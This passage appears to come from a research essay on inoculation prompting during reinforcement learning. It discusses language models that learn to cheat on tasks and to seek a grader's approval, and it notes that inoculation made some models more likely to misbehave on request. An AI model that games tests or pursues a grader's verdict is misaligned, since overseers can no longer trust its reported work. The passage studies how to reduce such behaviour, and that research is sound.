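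Repairing the tasks, where possible, is safer than explaining away the cheating. A reader of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* suggests removing opportunities to hack and giving each task a purpose that a helpful assistant would care about. The reader would label the tasks that developers can't repair and use inoculation prompts for those.

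Inoculation also has drawbacks. Developers have to know which fault to expect, and Jose and Stastny note that the instruction can make a model learn to cheat faster. Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues examined more likely to misbehave on request. Because of the triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found, developers would need to test an inoculated model with prompts that resemble its training as well as with ordinary ones.

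It is also unclear whether inoculation makes a model less reward-directed. One of Jose and Stastny's instructions told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests, which is nearly a request to pursue the grader's verdict. A model trained this way could be harmless in conversation and still care a great deal about passing tests. Misalignment scores wouldn't reveal that, but the method Højmark and colleagues used to measure reward-seeking might. Researchers could apply it to two models that had learned to cheat, one with the instruction and one without. If permission to cheat changes only how the model regards cheating, both models should follow the grader equally. If permission also weakens the link between success and the grader's approval, the inoculated model should follow the grader less.
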